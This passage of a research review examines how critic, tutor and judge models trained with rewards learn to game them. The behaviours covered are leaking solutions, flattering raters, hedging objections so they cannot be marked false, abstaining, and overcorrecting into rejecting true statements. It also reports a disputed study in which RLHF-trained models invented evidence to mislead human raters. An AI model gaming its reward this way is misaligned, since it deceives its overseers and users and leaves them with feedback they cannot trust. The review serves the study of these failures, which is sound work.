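They also found that programs changed more after CTRL's critiques than after the untrained model's. Similarity between the old and new programs, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.313 with CTRL and 0.482 with the untrained model. The trained critic may be better at recognising when a program needs restructuring, as they suggest, but copying solutions from the critiques would also lower the similarity.

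### Cleaner examples and shorter advice

Tang and colleagues took more precautions with RefCritic. In the prompt, they told the critic not to solve the problem itself and added "Do not expose any answer!" Before the imitation stage, they also used rules to remove example critiques that might leak the solution.

RefCritic's reinforcement learning had no filter for leaked answers, and its verdict reward does nothing to discourage them. A critic that correctly rejects an answer and then gives the right one can earn the full verdict and refinement rewards. The problems have short final answers, so a critic could leak one in a single line.

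During reinforcement learning, one RefCritic model's output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, and another's from 3,000 to 8,000. Tang and colleagues see this as a sign that the critiques became more detailed. Some of the extra text could be the critic solving the problem, which is a reasonable way to check an answer as long as the critic leaves the solution out of its feedback.

A test that required these critics to locate the first wrong step in a solution gives better evidence that they find faults. A separate model read the solution and the critique, but not the problem, and identified the step that the critique marked as wrong. A critique that gave only the correct answer would have been little help to this model. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen critic scored 68.0 out of 100, up from 49.7 for the model it started from. The other critic scored 77.1, up from 68.8. These gains come from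 imitation and reinforcement learning together, and a critic could still locate the error and then add the answer.

Another way to discourage leakage is to limit what a critique may contain. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic alongside an agent that does multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website and running simulated science experiments. The critic's prompt allows "at most 1–2" brief, high-level suggestions and tells it not to refer to details of the agent's attempt. The researchers set these limits to keep critiques consistent and training stable, but the limits also leave little room for a full solution.

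The critiques nevertheless became more specific during training. An outside model classified critiques as fine-grained if they identified a precise error or decision point. The share of fine-grained critiques rose from 13.46% to 42.05% on the shopping task and from 10.44% to 46.72% on the science task. Li and colleagues argue that the critic was adapting to an agent whose remaining mistakes were subtler, which is plausible. But the prompt did not change, so the result also suggests that a critic follows an instruction to stay general less closely when specific advice earns more. Their reward function adds to this pressure because improvements count for more when the agent is already close to a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 5.6 times as much as raising it from 0.10 to 0.15.

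Late in training on the shopping task, a second attempt raised the agent's score by 0.23 points without a critique and by 7.54 points with one. The critique clearly helped beyond the effect of a second try, but this comparison can't distinguish good advice from a leaked solution, which would also raise the score.

None of these three teams measured how often its critic gave away solutions after reinforcement learning. The best measurements come from tutor models, which are closely related to critics.

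### Tutors that tell the student the answer

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to tutor another language model in maths. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty $\lambda$ if a judge model objected in any of four checks, two for leaking the answer and two for unhelpful teaching.

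They tested the tutors on 500 new problems, with a different judge counting the conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda = 1.0$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
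| $\lambda = 1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda = 1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The untrained tutor leaked the answer in more than a quarter of conversations, and training on the student's success alone roughly tripled that rate. With the largest penalty for leaking, the rate fell well below the untrained tutor's, and the student still improved by almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor. The rate doesn't fall steadily across the intermediate penalties, so the differences between neighbouring penalties are probably partly noise.

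The penalty needed depends on the judge. If the judge objects to a share $d$ of conversations with a leak and a share $f$ of those without one, guiding the student earns more than telling only if

$$\lambda\,(d-f) > S_{\text{tell}} - S_{\text{guide}}$$

where the two $S$ terms are the student's success rates. Suppose the judge catches 90% of leaks, but each of its four assessments wrongly objects to 10% of good conversations. About 34% of good conversations then incur the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, leaking still pays if it raises the student's success rate by more than 28 points. A critic trained with a leakage penalty would face the same trade-off.

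In *The Assistance Dilemma*, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026) tried to remove the benefit of leaking the answer by changing the student's test. The student gets a variant of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and can see its own side of the conversation but not the tutor's. The tutor's reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves, so the reward is 0.25 if the student goes from 40% to 55%. If a judge finds that the tutor said something false or handed over the solution, a fixed penalty replaces the reward.

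Hiding the tutor's words during the test did not stop the tutor from giving away the solution. Without the judge's two checks, a 4-billion-parameter tutor did so in 61% of conversations, and the student gained 0.23. With the checks, the figures were 31% and 0.25. Leaking no longer raised the reward, but it didn't lower it either, so training didn't discourage it. A student can also copy the solution into its own messages, which remain visible during the test. The comparison used one training run per version. The remaining leaks could be ones that the judge used in training missed and the stronger judge used for testing caught.

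Macina and colleagues also tested the tutor from 2025 and found that it gave away the solution in 83% of conversations, compared with 93% for the model it started from. These rates are far higher than those in the table above, but leakage rates from different studies can't be compared directly. Macina and colleagues used a different model as the judge and also counted conversations in which the tutor left the student only a trivial step. The 2025 tutor helped the student more than its starting model did on the original problem, but not on a new problem with the tutor's words hidden. There, it raised the student's result by 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the starting model.

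Other tutors are trained with rewards that count leakage as one fault among many, such as the reward in *PEARL* (2026), which covers eight aspects of tutoring, including accuracy, emotional support and whether the tutor avoids giving away the answer. If the scores are averaged, a tutor could make up for a leak by doing well on the other seven. Replacing the whole reward with a penalty whenever the tutor leaks the answer prevents that.

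### Testing a critic for leakage

The most direct test of a critic would be to delete any solution from its critiques, have the answering model revise again, and compare the results. If accuracy rises by four points with the full critiques and by one point with the edited ones, about three points came from the leaked solutions. The edits would also have to remove algorithms described in words, like the one for the numbers in a circle. None of the critic studies above ran this test. Macina and colleagues came closest by hiding everything the tutor said, but that would be too strict for a critic because it would also remove the critique.

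Changing the answering model is easier. Xie and colleagues trained CTRL to help a Qwen coding model, then used it with GPT-4o, which solved 20.61% of the hard problems alone and 23.03% after one critique. CTRL's critiques led GPT-4o to fix 4.97% of all its programs. If CTRL had done this only by leaking corrected programs, it would have had to solve about one in sixteen of the problems GPT-4o had just failed. The model CTRL started from solved only 7.88% of all the problems, so leakage probably doesn't account for all the fixes. But GPT-4o also fixed 3.52% of its programs after critiques from the untrained Qwen model, and on a second benchmark it scored higher with those critiques (35.36%) than with CTRL's (33.39%).

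A weaker answering model would be a better test, because it may be able to copy a corrected program even when it couldn't fix its own from a description of the error. Xie and colleagues tried smaller answering models only with untrained critics that had seen the test results. With the largest critic, the pass rate rose by 50% for a 32-billion-parameter answering model and fell by 11% for one with 7 billion. That suggests that those critiques rarely contained programs the small model could copy. However, the percentages look like changes of one to five problems, and these tests didn't include critics trained with reinforcement learning.

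Another way to check for leaked solutions is to compare the critic's fixes with its own ability to solve the problems, which none of these teams did for its trained critic. Overall accuracy is too coarse for this. If CTRL recognised every wrong program and replaced it with a new attempt that had a 7.88% chance of being right, it would fix about 7.3% of all programs, more than the 4.73% it actually fixed for the Qwen model. A real second attempt would do worse, since the remaining problems are harder, so the 4.73% could come from either leaked solutions or real critiques. It would be better to compare problem by problem. Fixes on problems that the critic can't solve even in many attempts are unlikely to be leaks. If the critic fixed only problems it can solve, that would be a reason to read its critiques for hidden solutions.

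## Critics that flatter the rater or hedge

When a person or model rates its critiques, a critic may be able to earn reward by praising work the rater wrote, agreeing with the rater's opinions, or making objections too vague to mark as false, such as "this may fail on some inputs". Researchers have studied flattery and hedging mostly in ordinary assistants and in models that judge answers, so the evidence about critics is indirect.

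### Kinder feedback on the user's own work

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues asked assistants to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request, adding that the user had or had not written the text, or that the user liked or disliked it. GPT-4 judged whether the new feedback was more positive than the original. Assistants often gave the same text kinder feedback when the user said they wrote or liked it, and harsher feedback when the user said they disliked it.

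This shows that assistants adjust their feedback to the user, but not that they learned to do so from a reward. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) comes closer to testing that, because it compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, the model, Starling-LM, gave more positive feedback 70% of the time when the user liked a poem and 7% when the user disliked it. But on 100 poems it was only marginally more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5, the model it started from, so most of the habit was there before reinforcement learning. The reward model was trained on a dataset made with a language model, so the comparison is weak evidence about human raters.

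No published experiment seems to show a critic learning to flatter its raters during training. One likely reason is that most critics train on answers that another model wrote. A contractor who rates a critique of ChatGPT's code has no reason to enjoy praise of that code. The contractors who rated CriticGPT did favour their own critiques, but praising those would not have increased the critic's reward. Flattery should increase the reward more when people ask for comments on their own essays or programs and their reactions determine the reward.

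A critic might also favour authors who are not its raters. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested this by attaching prestigious or obscure author identities to scientific manuscripts, or leaving the authors out. One model gave an average score of 7.43 without a name, 7.44 with a prestigious one and 7.38 with an obscure one. The other model's scores varied as little, and neither model's detection of errors depended on the author.

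Human preferences reward agreement somewhat, though less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between assistants' answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Strong enough optimization can still amplify a small bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyses when this happens, cites OpenAI reports that attributed changes in a deployed model's behaviour to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

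Models can also learn to adjust to the evaluator. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with labels that indicate how strict its evaluator is. Ordinary training on a flawed reward left the rate of false agreement at 47.9%, about where it began (47.4%). With the labels, the rate fell to 21.6%, although it varied widely between runs. The rate rose again when the label suggested a more permissive evaluator. A critic that could tell from its prompt who would rate it might likewise try to please a lenient rater by raising fewer objections.

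Even without flattery, the critique a rater likes best may not be the most useful one. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), people did not always prefer the critique that led to the revision they preferred. A critique can also be polite without being flattering. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates the two by rewriting comments on personal conflicts to sound more receptive while keeping their conclusion about who was in the wrong. To test a critic, a developer could tell it that the rater wrote the answer and count how many known faults it still reports. A lower count would show that the critic is withholding criticism, while a change in tone alone would show only politeness.

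### A disputed result about misleading raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the best-known evidence that ratings can teach a model to mislead people, a rise in human error when judging answering models after training. In one setting, a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, with a reward model trained on general human preferences. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters accepted 46.7% of its answers before training and 70.2% after. The researchers describe trained models that invented or cherry-picked evidence for wrong answers, and they present this as a side effect of ordinary RLHF.

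Other researchers later tried to build on the work and found faults in the setup. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to 482 during training, so the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer correctly. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not detect an invented quotation. The starting model also chose answer B 88.5% of the time.

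They reran the general-preference setting with full stories for both models, a newer answering model that could fit them, and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy then rose along with the reward. When they cut the stories again in the new setup, accuracy fell substantially, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text was therefore a serious fault, but the rerun doesn't show that it alone caused the original result, because the change of model or prompt may also have mattered.

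The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they had withheld the story from one of their reward models to imitate raters too busy to check it. But the people in their study had the story and three minutes to judge each answer. The replication did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, one of which involved programming. About 30% of the programming problems had also lost part of their description, but nobody has shown how much that affected the result.

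The increase in human error is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it does illustrate what can happen when a reward model can't check the evidence. If a critic's reward model sees the critique but not the whole program, it can give an invented fault the same reward as a real one.

### Training against agreement

Training a model not to flatter can make it object too much. Cheng and colleagues trained Euston, which judges mathematical statements, because reasoning models tend to comply when asked to prove a false theorem. A simple rule scored its verdicts, so the model had no judge to flatter. After training, Euston called 79.0% of false statements false, up from 38.0%.

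The share of true statements rejected rose from 38.5% to 51.5% after training, but this doesn't by itself show overcorrection, because the original model often gave no readable verdict. The reported accuracy implies that the original model rejected about 65% of the true statements it did judge, so by that measure training lowered the rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the statements it failed to judge may have been harder.

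Euston still rejects half of all true statements, which makes it a poor filter for real mathematics. Cheng and colleagues calculate that if 1% of the statements in a collection are false, only about 1.5% of Euston's "false" verdicts would be correct. The score on an official benchmark rose from 40.37% to 86.89%, but that benchmark contains only false statements, so a model that called everything false would score even higher.

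*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) gives clearer evidence of overcorrection. In one test, a simulated user hesitantly suggested the right answers to 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Models trained with the paper's own reinforcement learning method accepted 64.8% to 79.6%. Prompting one model to reason step by step gave a similar rate of 75.2%, but such prompting did little to stop models from accepting false suggestions.

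A test therefore has to include users who are right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts how often a user's objection turns a correct answer into a wrong one and how often it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. A stubborn model would look good if only the first were counted. Training data also has to include users who are right. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used both correct and incorrect user opinions in its training pairs so that the model would not learn to "always disagree".

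Overcorrection resembles faults that critics already have. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives rules for auditing assistants that rebut true statements. In one of its examples, a user asks for a proof of a correct inequality and the assistant claims that the user reversed the sign, which from a critic would be an invented error. In another, a user asks whether the Earth is round and the assistant answers "No, it is not round, it is an oblate spheroid," which from a critic would be a nitpick.

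Even with balanced training data, reducing sycophancy may have side effects. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that reducing agreement with false claims made models less responsive to context in general. It also suggests that agreeing with a false claim and overpraising a user's work may be distinct problems. If so, training a critic to resist false claims may not stop it from overpraising.

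### When "I don't know" earns more than an answer

A model can also avoid being wrong by not committing itself. *Honesty Is a Race* includes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered grade-school maths problems. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering earns on average

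$$p - (1-p)\,\lambda$$

Abstaining therefore earns more once $\lambda$ exceeds $p/(1-p)$. The model was right 70.1% of the time before training, which puts the threshold at about 2.34. The researchers trained it for 100 steps with penalties on both sides of that value:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Test problems left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
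| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | At least 99% (both runs) |

The model abstained on 2% of the problems before training. With the largest penalty, it learned to abstain even on problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts. With a penalty of 2.93, slightly above the threshold, it kept answering because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. A bug finder trained slightly below its threshold can likewise recover if it improves quickly enough. With a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other before the model stopped answering, well short of the required 90%.

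The same calculation applies to a hypothetical critic that earns 1 for a true objection, loses $\lambda$ for a false one and earns nothing for staying silent. If 70% of its objections would be true, objecting earns more on average than silence as long as $\lambda$ is below about 2.3. If only 40% would be true, $\lambda$ has to be below about 0.67. A penalty that works for a strong critic could therefore silence a weak one before it has had time to improve.

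*ProCrit*, the sarcasm detector, rewards its critic in nearly this way. The critic gives each answer a score $s$ and earns $s-1$ if the answer is right and $1-s$ if it is wrong. The top score of 1 is safe because it always earns 0, while a score of 0 earns 1 on a wrong answer and −1 on a right one. The critic's expected reward is therefore higher if it objects whenever it thinks the answer is more likely wrong than right.

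### Objections too vague to be false

Staying silent at least leaves the reader with no false impression. A vague objection can earn more than silence if the rater gives it some credit. Suppose a program has a bug with probability 0.6, and the critic can name the bug correctly half the time. Suppose also that the rater gives half credit to "this may fail on some inputs" whenever the program has any bug, and never marks it false. These invented numbers give the following average rewards:

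| Penalty for a false objection | Names a specific bug | Says it may fail on some inputs | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

Once the penalty exceeds 0.4, the vague objection earns the most reward. It also incurs no penalty on a correct program, so the critic could attach it to every program. Increasing the penalty to discourage invented errors would strengthen the incentive to be vague. Giving no credit to objections that can't be checked would fix this, as when a bug finder has to supply an input that makes the program fail.

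Critics can hedge with scores as well as with words. DeepSeek's proof verifier loses reward in proportion to the distance between its score and the mathematician's, and the possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. A verifier that always answers 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away, so it always earns at least half the maximum reward. Suppose it estimates that a proof has a 45% chance of deserving 0, a 45% chance of deserving 1 and a 10% chance of deserving 0.5. Answering 0.5 earns 0.55 on average and either extreme earns 0.50, so the verifier does best by giving the score it considers least likely. Comparing how often it gives 0.5 with how often mathematicians do would show whether it learned to hedge this way.

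ProCrit's reward gives middling scores no such advantage. Its answers are either right or wrong, and a middling score gains or loses half as much as an objection would, so on average it never earns more than the better of the two extreme scores.

### How judges respond to doubt

Hedging may lower a critic's reward when that reward depends on a judge's impression. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by having language models judge answers containing phrases that express certainty or doubt. The phrases affected every judge's verdicts. More capable judges changed their verdicts less often, and when both answers contained the same phrase, there was no clear bias in either direction.

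More confident wording can also make the same content look better. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), researchers rewrote scientific papers in more confident language without changing the research. Model reviewers then commented more positively on the papers' methods, theory and contribution, as well as their presentation. A critic rewarded by a similar judge might do better by stating a doubtful fault as certain than by admitting doubt, which would make its false alarms harder to spot.

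There is less evidence about people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites earlier work in which people approved flawed answers because they sounded assertive. But assistants used more weasel words on politically sensitive questions after RLHF, so whether raters favor assertive wording may depend on the subject. Neither finding is about critiques. A direct test would give raters the same objections, some of them false, in plain and hedged wording and compare the scores.
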